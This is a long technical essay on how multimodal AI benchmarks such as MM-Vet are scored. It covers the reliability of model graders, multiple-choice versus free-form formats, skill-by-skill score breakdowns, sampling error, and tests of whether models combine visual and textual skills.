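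Combining graders increased the error from 0.042 for GPT-4 alone to 0.090 for GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus, and to 0.150 for all five models together. Each combined error is almost exactly the average of the separate errors; for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, (0.042 + 0.137) / 2 ≈ 0.090. Averaging two graders' scores reduces the error only when one is too high and the other too low. Combining may not have helped because GPT-4 is already right about most answers, so a second grader only pulls the score away from the correct value. Yu and colleagues expect combining graders to help once other models grade as well as GPT-4.

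The examples in the prompt also brought GPT-4's scores closer to the human scores. The difference was 0.063 without examples and 0.062 with the four simplest equation examples. Adding "−5 or 5" reduced it to 0.055, then the meme answer with full marks to 0.052, and the partly correct meme answer to 0.042. The less clear-cut examples probably helped most because GPT-4 can already grade simple equations without examples. But the total improvement was only about three points over 138 answers, so each example's measured contribution could easily be due to chance.

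This check used only answers from MM-ReAct, a system in which GPT-4 uses separate tools to describe images, read text and do calculations. GPT-4 was therefore grading its own output, and it may be less accurate with other models' answers. The check also left out 80 of the 218 questions, including the long essays, where two careful people might disagree over whether an answer deserves 0.6 or 0.8.

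Later studies of other image benchmarks found reasonable but weaker agreement. For *LogiScope-VQA* (2026), a test of spotting hazards in warehouses and other industrial settings, researchers had a model grade 100 open-ended answers three times each. It repeated its own verdict more than 93% of the time and agreed with human experts more than 87% of the time. A grader can therefore be consistent and still make mistakes. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) compared the grades that GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave to 250 answers, drawn equally from each part of the score range. Their agreement was 0.867 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. GPT-5-mini's verdicts also agreed well with human ratings, with a correlation of 0.82. Most of the discrepancies arose because the grader matched superficial keywords or was too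 lenient.

A grader may also score answers from its own family of models too highly, because they resemble what it would have written. MM-Vet v2 is exposed to this bias in two ways, because GPT-4V drafted its long reference answers and GPT-4 grades the results. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to grade GPT-5.1, another OpenAI model, and the grades matched human labels for 99.5% of 200 answers. According to the paper, its checks still cannot rule out this bias. Such close agreement leaves little room for it on questions with a clear right answer, but there is much more room for it when grading essays.

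### Details that are missing from the reference answer

MM-Vet's grader receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the image. This prevents grading errors from misreading the image, but the grader can't check any detail that the reference answer leaves out.

Suppose a model is asked how many tomatoes are in a photograph, and it replies, "Five, next to a knife with a red handle." The reference answer is 5. If there is no knife, the second half of the reply is invented, but GPT-4 cannot tell that from the text. The prompt also has no instruction to deduct marks for claims that go beyond the reference. A model that invents details can therefore score as well as one that describes only what is in the picture. The risk is greatest for long descriptions, which contain too many claims for any reference answer to cover completely.

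Showing the grader the image may improve its judgments only slightly. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) gave models two answers to a question about an image, without a reference answer, and checked how often they chose the one people preferred. On one benchmark, GPT-4o chose correctly 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. For each of the six models compared, the image added less than three percentage points on that benchmark and less than five on another.

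The models mostly chose the more informative answer. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park, which the picture doesn't show. One answer says so, while the other gives a name and claims that it is written on a bench. The grader picks the invented name, although when asked the question directly, the same model correctly replies that the name is not visible. Across the models, accuracy was 41 to 59 points lower when the more informative answer was the wrong one. Length explains only part of this gap. When Zou and colleagues made the answers equally long, the gap for GPT-4o shrank from 59 to 45 points.

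Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar problem with a more controlled method. They changed only a visual detail in correct answers, such as a colour or a count, and kept the reasoning plausible. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, rated the altered answer at least as highly as the correct one in 30.5% of cases. In roughly half of these errors, it had misperceived the image. In the rest, it answered a direct question about the detail correctly but still didn't rate the altered answer lower. Flex-Judge, a model of similar size made for grading, failed in 23.5% of cases. Training Flex-Judge on such altered answers reduced its error rate to 14.3%.

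Other studies also found graders too generous when they had to judge from the image or video itself. In *Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini whether a given verb described an image. Both accepted too many verbs, and they often disagreed with each other. In *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?* (2025), GPT-4o and Video-LLaVA, an early open video model, each gave GPT-4o mini's answers about videos an average of 3.9 out of 5. A text-only grading system that had the reference answers gave them 2.6.

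Giving the grader the reference answer seems to matter more than giving it the image. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compared grading with and without a reference on MATH, a set of text-only mathematics problems whose answers a program can verify. It measured the graders' agreement with the verified results using Scott's pi, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 without the correct answer and 0.98 with it. Qwen3-1.7B, almost 400 times smaller, reached 0.97 with the correct answer. Deciding whether two answers mean the same thing is usually much easier than solving the problem.

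This is encouraging for most of MM-Vet's short questions. It is less relevant to memes and essays, because one reference can't represent every good answer. Chandak and colleagues note that matching can be harder than direct checking when a question has many valid solutions. A grader with both the image and the reference could in principle catch the invented knife, if it used the image. Zou and colleagues partly did this without a human-written reference, by having the grader first correct both candidate answers against the image and then use the corrected version for comparison. This raised accuracy by up to 9.8%.

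### When the grader changes

GPT-4 sometimes scores the same answer differently, even at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from its output. Yu and colleagues therefore grade every answer five times and report the average. The variation is small, with margins of 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points on the totals in their main comparison.

Replacing the grader makes a much larger difference. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (Zhang, Su et al., 2025) graded the same MM-Vet answers from 12 models with two versions of GPT-4o, from May and August 2024. Both versions ranked the models in the same order, but the August version's scores were consistently 6% higher. It tended to give 1.0 to nearly correct answers, while the May version gave them 0.9. Comparing scores from different versions could easily put the wrong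 model first, since only 0.8 points separated the two best models on MM-Vet v2.

Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-4 Turbo as the grader caused an even larger shift on MT-Bench, a test of text-only conversation. *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that the average score for the same answers fell from 3.36 to 2.48 on a ten-point scale, a drop of 26%.

A grader may change even if its name stays the same. Yu and colleagues specified a dated version, gpt-4-0613, and offered a free online evaluator so that researchers would not have to pay OpenAI's fees. In *Score change*, a discussion on the evaluator's page, a user called jh-parking reported that LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers had scored 31.1 a few weeks earlier and that the same answers now scored about 28.3. The sample answers supplied for another LLaVA model scored 29.4, although the published result for that model was 32.9. The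 reply blamed the copy of gpt-4-0613 on Microsoft's Azure service, which the evaluator was using. The MM-Vet v2 paper lists a third score for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the original MM-Vet, 34.2, perhaps for a new set of answers.

There is no longer one standard grader. The reply to jh-parking recommended either OpenAI's own gpt-4-0613 or the GPT-4 Turbo used in VLMEvalKit, an open toolkit for running models on hundreds of benchmarks. Yu and colleagues' online evaluator now offers GPT-4.1 for free. According to VLMEvalKit's *Quickstart*, the toolkit uses a model grader only if the user has set up access to one. Otherwise it searches the output for "Yes", "No" or an option letter, which does not work for MM-Vet.

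The original grader is also disappearing. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* (2026) lists GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo among the models OpenAI planned to retire after September 2026. Once gpt-4-0613 is gone, nobody can reproduce the scores from 2023 and 2024 exactly. To compare an old model with a new one, researchers will have to grade both models' answers with the same current grader, which is possible only if someone kept the old answers.

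A grader with openly available weights would avoid this problem, because anyone can keep a copy. In 2024 this was hardly an option, because none of the open models Yu and colleagues tried came close to GPT-4. Chandak and colleagues' result with Qwen3-1.7B suggests that an open grader is now an option, at least for short answers.

### Is multiple choice the better alternative?

Zhang and colleagues concluded from the shifting scores that benchmarks should stop using free-form answers. A program can grade multiple-choice questions by comparing letters, so the scores stay comparable for years. Good wrong options take a lot of work to write, so their system, AutoConverter, automates this with several copies of GPT-4o. Some propose wrong options that reflect a particular kind of mistake, such as misreading the image, while others pick the most tempting ones and check that only one option is right.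 On questions from the exam benchmark MMMU, four models averaged 40.7% with these options and 41.8% with the original human-written ones, so the automatic options were about as hard.

Chandak and colleagues doubt that hard options are enough. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. On MMMU-Pro, which has ten options per question, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Options written by language models seem to make the correct one easier to guess. The trained model scored 39% on MMLU, a text-only exam benchmark with four options per question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options, many of them written by GPT-4 Turbo, even though having more options should make guessing much harder. The options therefore contain clues to the correct answer, though models under test do not necessarily use them.

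Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, chose the opposite remedy from Zhang and colleagues. They work at DatologyAI, a company that selects training data for AI models, and their benchmark, DatBench, consists of questions from 33 existing datasets, sorted into nine capabilities such as counting and chart understanding. They ran 27 models on these questions and processed them in four steps:

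1. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions wherever possible and had Qwen3-30B, an open language model, compare the free-form answers with the reference answers.
2. They discarded questions that models could answer without the image.
3. They had GPT-5.2 inspect every question that all 27 models had failed, and removed those that were ambiguous, wrongly labelled or too blurred to answer. In the spatial reasoning category, this eliminated 42% of the questions.
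4. They kept the questions that best separated strong models from weak ones, measured by the correlation between answering a question correctly and doing well overall.

DatBench reserves up to a fifth of its space for valid questions that every model failed, so that better models still have something to solve. The selection makes testing 13 times faster on average. Joshi and colleagues also published a larger version without the fourth step.

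Removing the options had the clearest effect on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams. Average accuracy fell from 77.56% to 40.53%, and even the model with the best multiple-choice score lost almost 35 points. Lucky guesses explain less than half of the drop. If models could answer 40.53% of the questions without options and guessed the rest from four choices, they would score 40.53 + 59.47/4, or about 55%, which leaves another 22 points to explain. The options may have helped models rule out wrong answers or recognize a term they could not produce themselves. Some questions may also have become unclear without their options, or Qwen3-30B may have rejected acceptable answers. The average can't separate these explanations, so it would be wrong to treat the full 37 points as missing ability.

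Guessing also makes faulty questions harder to find. According to Joshi and colleagues, if *M* models guess on a question with *N* options, the probability that at least one gets it right is 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*M*. With 27 models and four options, that is 99.96%. The models would therefore almost never all fail a question with a wrong reference answer, so the third step would miss it.

Joshi and colleagues could not remove the answer options from every question. In some LogicVista puzzles, the options are pictures, one of which continues a sequence. Many questions in MMBench and in MME-RealWorld, a set of detailed real-world images, make sense only with their options, which show what kind of answer is wanted. For example, when a scene contains very many objects, the options may only distinguish tens from hundreds, and asking for an exact count would test something else. For questions that need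 their options, Joshi and colleagues adopted MMBench's method of repeating each question with the options reordered. Some models that had scored 20% to 30% in the ordinary format dropped to nearly zero.

All 27 models had between one and ten billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. On AI2D, the two formats gave more similar results for models that scored above 80% with options than for weaker ones, so the gap may be smaller for the strongest systems. The choice of format also depends on the question. The sum the girl at the board must finish works either way, though four options would expose a misread digit if the model's result was not among them. Offering four explanations of the Iceland meme would give away the joke, and a 150-word summary of a table has no multiple-choice version.

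## What does a skill-by-skill breakdown show that a total score hides?

For every system they tested on MM-Vet, Yu and colleagues published the average grade across all answers, along with averages for each skill and combination of skills. The systems date from 2023 and are long out of date, but their scores still illustrate what a breakdown can add to a total and how it can mislead.

### Equal totals, different profiles

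GPT-4V and a later version, GPT-4V-Turbo, have almost the same total score when Turbo receives high-detail images. The table also includes Turbo's scores with low-detail images. All scores are percentages.

| Skill | Questions | GPT-4V | Turbo, low detail | Turbo, high detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 150 | 67.5 | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| OCR | 96 | 68.3 | 59.2 | 75.9 |
| Knowledge | 84 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 53.7 |
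| Language generation | 80 | 60.7 | 60.2 | 57.3 |
| Spatial awareness | 75 | 69.4 | 58.4 | 76.8 |
| Math | 26 | 58.6 | 46.2 | 69.5 |
| **Total** | **218** | **67.7** | **60.2** | **67.6** |

GPT-4V and Turbo in high detail had nearly the same total score, but Turbo was ahead by 7.6 points on OCR, 7.4 on spatial awareness and 10.9 on math, and behind on the other three skills. These differences cancel out because of the mix of questions. Turbo gained about seven questions' worth of marks on the 96 questions that involve reading and lost about as much on the other 122. On these figures, Turbo was the better choice for checking receipts and GPT-4V for identifying things in photographs.

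Yu and colleagues report that Claude 3 Opus and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max tied on MM-Vet v2, with a total score of 55.8. But Claude scored 46.1 on questions with several images or alternating images and text, compared with 27.3 for Qwen. On math, Qwen led by 60.2 to 42.9.

### Tracing a change to its cause

Comparing different models rarely shows why one did better, because they differ in so many ways. Turbo's two columns are more informative because they come from the same model with one setting changed. In low detail, the model receives a reduced version of the picture. Switching to high detail raised OCR by 16.7 points, while recognition rose by only 1.6 and knowledge fell by 1.1. This is what one would expect if the main problem in low detail was illegible small text.

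Spatial awareness rose by 18.4 points, even more than OCR, but the scores for combinations of skills suggest that Turbo probably did not get better at judging positions. Of the 75 questions that need spatial awareness, 61 also need OCR. On the 12 that need only recognition and spatial awareness, such as what is to the left of a laptop, Turbo scored 75.0 at both settings. On questions that need OCR and spatial awareness, its score rose from 58.4 to 82.5, and on those that also need math, from 50.0 to 85.8. Turbo's total gain was equivalent to 16 more questions answered correctly, and about 11 of those came from these two combinations, which mostly involve tables, charts, instructions and floor plans.

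The tool-using system MM-ReAct allows a similar comparison. Yu and colleagues tested one version with GPT-3.5 and another with GPT-4, both with the same tools. Microsoft's image services supplied captions, the text in the image and the positions of objects. Bing supplied search results, and another tool did calculations by writing short programs.

| Skills needed | MM-ReAct with GPT-3.5 | MM-ReAct with GPT-4 |
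|---|---|---|
| Recognition only | 33.1 | 33.0 |
| OCR only | 60.0 | 83.0 |
| OCR, spatial awareness | 28.8 | 69.2 |
| OCR, math | 9.1 | 63.6 |
| **All questions** | **27.9** | **44.6** |

Using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 made no difference to pure recognition. Neither language model receives the image in this system, so GPT-4 could not recover details that the captions left out, but it could make much better use of the text and coordinates from the tools. Yu and colleagues attribute the good result on OCR and math to the specialised tools. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 had the same tools and scored the equivalent of one question out of 11.

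Transformers Agent, a tool-using system from Hugging Face, came last of the 16 systems in the main comparison, with a total of 13.4. It also ran on GPT-4, but with different tools. It scored 49.1 on pure recognition, well above MM-ReAct, and 0 on pure OCR. A developer who saw only the total might have given up on the system, but the breakdown suggests replacing or repairing its reading tool first.

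### The mix of questions can decide the winner

MM-ReAct with GPT-4 had the highest total in that main comparison, which did not include GPT-4V. The version of LLaVA-13B built on the language model LLaMA-2 came second, with 32.9. Yet it scored much higher than MM-ReAct on pure recognition (59.5 against 33.0) and much lower on pure OCR (36.2 against 83.0).

Imagine a test with only these two types of question, where *p* is the share of recognition questions. The expected totals are

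MM-ReAct: 33.0*p* + 83.0(1 − *p*)

LLaVA: 59.5*p* + 36.2(1 − *p*)

MM-ReAct scores 46.8 points higher than LLaVA on OCR and 26.5 points lower on recognition. If recognition makes up a share *p* of the total score and OCR makes up the rest, the two models' totals are equal when 46.8(1 − *p*) = 26.5*p*, so *p* = 46.8/73.3, or about 64%.

| Share of recognition questions | MM-ReAct | LLaVA | Winner |
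|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58.0 | 47.9 | MM-ReAct |
| 64% | 51.0 | 51.1 | Practically a tie |
| 80% | 43.0 | 54.8 | LLaVA |

Each ranking would be correct for its own test. The designers would have determined which model came first, perhaps without realising it, when they decided how many questions of each type to write.

MM-Vet has 37 pure recognition questions and 12 pure OCR questions, so recognition makes up 76% of its single-skill questions. On these 49 questions, LLaVA would lead by 53.8 to 45.2. MM-ReAct's overall lead comes from the combined questions, particularly those that need OCR. It scored 65.7 on all questions that need OCR, compared with LLaVA's 22.7, while LLaVA led by about 41 to 28 on the 122 questions that don't. Questions that need OCR make up 44% of MM-Vet. If they had made up less than about 23%, and both systems had kept the same average on each group, LLaVA would have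 led overall.

This effect appears in the published comparison with Bard, which left out the 50 questions about pictures with faces. On the remaining 168 questions, MM-ReAct's total rose from 44.6 to 48.1 and LLaVA's fell from 32.9 to 30.3, so the gap between them grew from 11.7 points to 17.8. The LLaVA version built on LLaMA-2 led a version with higher image resolution by 32.9 to 32.5 on the full set, but trailed it by 30.3 to 31.5 without the faces. Bard had the highest total in this comparison, 53.5, and led on recognition, knowledge and language generation, while MM-ReAct led on the other three skills.

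On the original MM-Vet questions, Qwen-VL-Max led Claude 3 Opus by 66.6 to 58.6. MM-Vet v2 added 299 questions, and the two models tied on the full set. If their scores on the original 218 questions stayed the same, Claude must have led on the new ones by about 54 to 48. The new questions include sequences of images, on which Qwen did badly.

### Good at naming, poor at explaining

InstructBLIP-14B had a total score of 25.6, near the middle of the ranking. Yet it had the best score of the 16 systems, 74.3, on questions that require only recognition, such as what kind of bird is in the picture or whether all the cats are the same colour. It scored only 9.0 on language generation.

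Yu and colleagues suggest that training on VQAv2 and GQA explains InstructBLIP's strength in recognition. The same short-answer training may have contributed to its weakness in long answers. InstructBLIP-14B scored 8.1 on questions that combine recognition, knowledge and language generation. LLaMA-Adapter v2-7B, a smaller model with more varied training data, scored 54.1 on pure recognition but 35.3 on these combined questions.

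The skill scores alone would not have revealed InstructBLIP's strength on questions that need only recognition. Its score across all 150 questions that need recognition works out at only about 31, because 78 of them also require a long answer. LLaVA-13B had the highest overall recognition score of the 16 systems, at 39.2. Which of the two was better at recognition in 2023 therefore depends on whether you count all of these questions or only those that need no other skill. The recognition-only score was more useful to someone who wanted a model to sort photographs by content, and the overall score to someone who wanted descriptions of them.

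### How much of a total is chance?

The standard error of a total score, which comes from the choice of questions, is easy to estimate if every answer is scored as right (1) or wrong (0).

Suppose a model would get a share *p* of all possible questions right. A single answer then differs from *p* by 1 − *p* if it is right and by *p* if it is wrong. The average squared difference, or variance, is

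*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

Averaging *N* independent answers divides the variance by *N*. The standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

For GPT-4V on MM-Vet, *p* is 0.677 and *N* is 218, so the standard error is √(0.677 × 0.323 / 218), or about 3.2 percentage points. For a model that scores 71.8 on the 517 questions of MM-Vet v2, the standard error is about 2.0 points. A 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, so GPT-4V's true average could plausibly be anywhere from 61 to 74.

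This estimate of the error may be too high, because MM-Vet gives partial marks, which vary less than full marks and zeros with the same average. It may also be too low, because the questions are not independent. Ten ask how to cook or make something in a photograph, ten ask for an introduction to a film and ten ask for an introduction to a painting. A model that does well on one film poster will probably do well on the others, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Yu and colleagues also did not draw the questions at random from a larger collection. The formula therefore gives only the approximate size of the error.

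The published totals have much smaller margins. On MM-Vet v2, Yu and colleagues report 71.8 ± 0.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 71.0 ± 0.2 for GPT-4o, and call Claude the best model. These margins cover only the variation between five gradings of the same answers by GPT-4. They do not cover the choice of questions or how a model's answers might change if it were asked again, so they do not prove that the difference between the models is real.

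The 0.8-point difference equals about four of the 517 questions. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.0² + 2.0²), or about 2.8 points. Because they answered the same questions, it is probably smaller. It is roughly √(*d*/*N*), where *d* is the share of questions that only one model got right and *N* is the number of questions. If *d* were 20%, the standard error would still be about 2.0 points, more than twice the difference. The difference would reach two standard errors only if the models differed on just four or so questions and Claude got all of them right.

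Among the 16 largest skill combinations, Claude led on nine and GPT-4o on seven, often by a wide margin. Claude was ahead by 66.7 to 25.0 on recognition, OCR and spatial awareness together, while GPT-4o was ahead by 72.6 to 41.0 on recognition, knowledge and spatial awareness, so either model could be slightly better overall.

The same caution applies to much of the 2023 ranking. Eleven of the 16 systems had totals between 22.1 and 28.1, and each total has a standard error of up to 3 points, so most of their order could be due to chance. Yu and colleagues observe that larger models usually did better but name InstructBLIP as an exception, because its 8B version scored 26.2 and its 14B version 25.6. That difference amounts to little more than one question. GPT-4V's lead of 23 points over MM-ReAct is far too large to be due to chance.

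Later leaderboards have the same problem and usually omit the breakdown too. HyperAI's *Visual Question Answering On Mm Vet* lists only totals. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash leads with 81.2 ± 0.4, followed by another experimental Gemini with 78.1 ± 0.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 74.2 and Qwen2-VL-72B 74.0, a difference equivalent to less than half a question. As a rough guide, if two models differ on a fifth of the questions, the gap between them must be about 6 points on MM-Vet, or 4 on MM-Vet v2, to reach two standard errors.

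### Which differences between profiles are large enough?

Scores for single skills are based on fewer questions than the total, so their errors are larger. The table applies the same formula to some of the comparisons above. It treats the two scores in each comparison as independent, which probably overstates the error, since both come from the same questions.

| Comparison | Questions | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
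|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA over MM-ReAct, pure recognition | 37 | 26.5 | 11 |
| MM-ReAct over LLaVA, pure OCR | 12 | 46.8 | 18 |
| Turbo high over low detail, all OCR | 96 | 16.7 | 7 |
| Turbo high detail over GPT-4V, all OCR | 96 | 7.6 | 6 |
| Turbo high detail over GPT-4V, all math | 26 | 10.9 | 13 |

The evidence is fairly strong that LLaVA and MM-ReAct have opposite strengths and that image detail affects OCR. It is much weaker for the contrast between GPT-4V and Turbo. Turbo's lead in math amounts to fewer than three questions out of 26, which is too small to justify choosing between the two without more tests. Even the 64% at which LLaVA overtakes MM-ReAct is only approximate, since it would have been 59% if LLaVA had got one more of the 12 OCR questions right.

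Comparing many combinations adds to the risk. Even two equally good models would differ by more than two standard errors on about one of 16 combinations by chance. A reader who searches the breakdown for the largest gap is therefore likely to find one that would disappear with new questions. It is safer to decide which skills matter before looking at the scores.

### Combinations with one or two questions

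The samples for combinations of skills are often tiny. The table gives the number of MM-Vet questions for each combination and the scores of three systems. MM-ReAct's scores, weighted by number of questions, average 44.6, which matches its published total.

| Skills needed | Questions | LLaVA-13B | MM-ReAct with GPT-4 | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, knowledge, generation | 62 | 29.8 | 22.5 | 55.5 |
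| Recognition | 37 | 59.5 | 33.0 | 89.2 |
| OCR, spatial | 26 | 21.2 | 69.2 | 68.6 |
| OCR, spatial, math | 14 | 14.3 | 78.6 | 73.9 |
| OCR | 12 | 36.2 | 83.0 | 77.5 |
| Recognition, spatial | 12 | 58.3 | 25.0 | 83.3 |
| OCR, math | 11 | 0.0 | 63.6 | 44.5 |
| Recognition, knowledge | 9 | 27.8 | 44.4 | 38.9 |
| Recognition, OCR, knowledge, generation | 8 | 3.5 | 68.2 | 78.2 |
| Recognition, OCR, spatial, generation | 8 | 56.8 | 88.0 | 76.5 |
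| Recognition, OCR, spatial | 7 | 28.6 | 14.3 | 42.9 |
| Recognition, OCR | 4 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| OCR, knowledge, spatial | 3 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 66.7 |
| Recognition, knowledge, spatial | 2 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| OCR, spatial, generation | 2 | 8.0 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| Recognition, OCR, spatial, math | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The nine smallest skill combinations have only 44 questions between them. On the combination of OCR, knowledge and spatial awareness, MM-ReAct scored 0 with GPT-4 and 100 with GPT-3.5. These scores don't show that GPT-3.5, the weaker language model, is perfect at something GPT-4 cannot do at all, because the combination has only three questions: one about the layers of the Earth, one about a food web and one about the temperature of two gases.

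The last row has only one question, about the girl at the board, and is even less informative. GPT-4V scored 0 on it and MM-ReAct with GPT-3.5 scored 80. Each published score is an average of five gradings by GPT-4, so 80 could mean five grades of 0.8, or four full marks and one 0. Either way, the score is weak evidence of an ability to combine four skills.

Some of the published explanations rest on equally small differences. On recognition and spatial awareness, the LLaVA version with higher image resolution scored 66.7 and the version built on LLaMA-2 scored 58.3. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that higher resolution contributes significantly. With 12 questions, the difference is one question (8/12 against 7/12). The two versions also have different language models, so resolution may not be the cause even if the difference is real. Turbo, where only the image setting differed, did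 not improve on this combination.

One difficult picture can also have a large effect on a score. GPT-4V scored 42.9 on questions that combine recognition, OCR and spatial awareness, getting three of the seven right. Two of the four it got wrong are about the same photograph of a car park. It put a blue car in space 33, which is empty, and the red car in space 87 instead of 31.

With so few questions, mistakes in the dataset can also affect scores. The answer to one pure recognition question is "Michelle Yeoh" in Yu and colleagues' own copy on Hugging Face, but "Yuh-Jung Youn" in a copy made for another testing toolkit. In one of the 12 pure OCR questions, the name on a jeweller's sign begins with "Luxmi" in one copy and "Lexmi" in the other. A single changed answer can move a model's score by up to 2.7 points on pure recognition and 8.3 on pure OCR.

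### Skills that never appear alone

Collecting more questions of the same kinds would reduce the sampling error, but it would not separate skills that always occur together. For example, all 26 math questions in MM-Vet also need OCR. LLaVA-13B scored 7.7 on math, compared with 69.2 for MM-ReAct with GPT-4. But LLaVA also scored only 22.7 on OCR, so it may often have failed to read the problem, and its math score does not show that it was bad at arithmetic.

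The dataset has no questions that require math but no reading of text in the image, though a few would have separated the two skills. For example, a question could show some apples, state in the prompt that each costs 40 cents, and ask for the total price. The model would have to count and multiply but not read anything in the image. If LLaVA did well on such questions, its low math score would reflect a problem with reading.

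Knowledge and language generation overlap almost as much. Of the 80 questions that require a long answer, 70 also need knowledge. MM-ReAct scored highest of the 16 systems on language generation, at 35.0, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the quality of GPT-4. That is still strangely low for a language model that wrote fluent essays in 2023.

MM-ReAct's scores on combinations of skills suggest why. On the ten questions that need a long answer but no knowledge, mostly summaries of tables and graphs, it scored about 86. On the 62 that need recognition, knowledge and language generation, it scored 22.5. In many of those, it first had to identify a dish, a painting or a plant disease from the captions it received. If it named the wrong dish, even a well-written recipe would earn little credit. The reference answers may also have lowered the scores. The one for egg rolls is an entire recipe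 copied from the internet, including the remark that the cook's family has used it for 300 years. A good recipe could differ from it in many details. A low score for language generation can therefore come from poor recognition, missing knowledge or a reference answer that is hard to match, even if the writing is excellent.

Comparing combinations that differ by one skill doesn't reliably isolate that skill. For example, GPT-4V scored 44.5 on questions that need OCR and math, but 73.9 on questions that also need spatial awareness. If the comparison isolated spatial awareness, these scores would suggest that requiring it made the questions much easier.

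Chance could explain part of this, because the two groups have only 11 and 14 questions. But most of the stronger systems showed the same pattern. Bard scored 18.2 on the questions that don't need spatial awareness and 56.4 on those that do, and Turbo in high detail scored 54.5 and 85.8. On MM-Vet v2, GPT-4o scored 63.6 and 99.3. Most likely, the OCR and math questions that don't need spatial awareness are harder. They include an equation with two solutions and a puzzle in which the model must work out what a redefined "X" operator does. Some of the questions that also need spatial awareness only ask which of two rooms is bigger, so a guess is right half the time.

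Yu and colleagues also told GPT-4V to give "a short and concise response", which may have lowered its score by making it less likely to work through calculations step by step. GPT-4V scored 63.6 on the combination of OCR and math in MM-Vet v2, compared with 44.5 in MM-Vet, although both appear to contain the same 11 questions. MM-Vet's labels record which skills a question needs but not how much of each, so a question with three labels can be easier than one with two.

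## Does a low score on combined tasks mean that a model cannot combine skills?

A model that gives the wrong number for the girl at the board may be unable to combine the four skills involved, or it may have combined them correctly but misread one digit. It scores 0 either way. Each extra skill that a question requires adds another chance of an ordinary mistake.

### What counts as a low score?

Suppose a question needs three skills and a model applies each of them correctly 90% of the time. If mistakes in one skill are unrelated to mistakes in the others, the model gets everything right with probability

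0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

Its score drops from 90% to about 73%, although it has no trouble combining skills.

In practice the mistakes may be related. A blurred photograph, for example, makes both objects and text harder to recognise. If all three skills fail on the same tenth of the questions, the score stays at 90%. If they never fail on the same question, they spoil three different tenths, and the score is 70%. Any score from 70% to 90% is therefore possible without a failure to combine. In general, if *k* skills have success rates *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, the share of questions on which all of them succeed lies between

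max(0, 1 − (1 − *p*₁) − … − (1 − *p*ₖ)) and min(*p*₁, …, *p*ₖ)

| Success rate of each skill | Skills needed | Lowest possible score | Score if mistakes are unrelated | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 90% | 3 | 70% | 73% | 90% |
| 90% | 4 | 60% | 66% | 90% |
| 60% | 3 | 0% | 22% | 60% |

The skill levels in the last row are closer to those of 2023 models. When skills are that weak, even a score of zero on combined tasks would not prove that a model fails to combine them.

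The limits also hold only if all the success rates come from the same questions. Benchmarks usually test single skills with separate questions, which may be easier or harder. On MM-Vet, for example, GPT-4V did better on the four questions that need both recognition and OCR than on those that need only one of the two, which would be impossible if the limits applied.

### Two calls to the same model

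A better test changes how the model receives a question and keeps the question the same. Ontalvilla, Ormazabal and Azkune (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities*, chose tasks that need one visual skill followed by one textual skill, and ran each task in three ways:

- **Direct:** The model receives the image and the question and answers.
- **Chained:** The model first receives the image and reports only what it sees, for example by copying out the text. A second call to the same model then supplies this report and asks for the answer.
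- **Oracle:** The model receives a correct report instead of its own and only has to do the textual part.

The skill composition gap is the chained score minus the direct score. A positive gap means that the model has abilities it does not fully use when it answers directly, since nothing else helped it in the chained version. The other differences are informative too:

100 − direct = (100 − oracle) + (oracle − chained) + (chained − direct)

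The terms on the right are roughly the points lost to weak textual reasoning, visual errors, and poor combination of skills. They are differences between averages, so they do not explain individual wrong answers.

Researchers had earlier described something similar in text-only models. According to *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the term "compositionality gap" refers to cases where models answer the parts of a question correctly but fail to combine those answers into the final one.

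### Problems printed in a picture

For their first task, Ontalvilla and colleagues turned text-only questions into images, so the model had to read each question and then solve it. The questions came from two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and MATH), two sets of school science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge) and the exam benchmark MMLU. The table gives average scores over the five sets, in percent.

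| Model | Direct | Chained | Oracle | Skill composition gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B | 18.9 | 41.1 | 47.9 | 22.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 29.1 | 45.7 | 54.3 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 55.4 | 74.5 | 77.0 | 19.1 |
| Molmo-7B | 53.1 | 61.8 | 66.3 | 8.8 |
| Molmo-72B | 75.4 | 80.9 | 86.2 | 5.4 |
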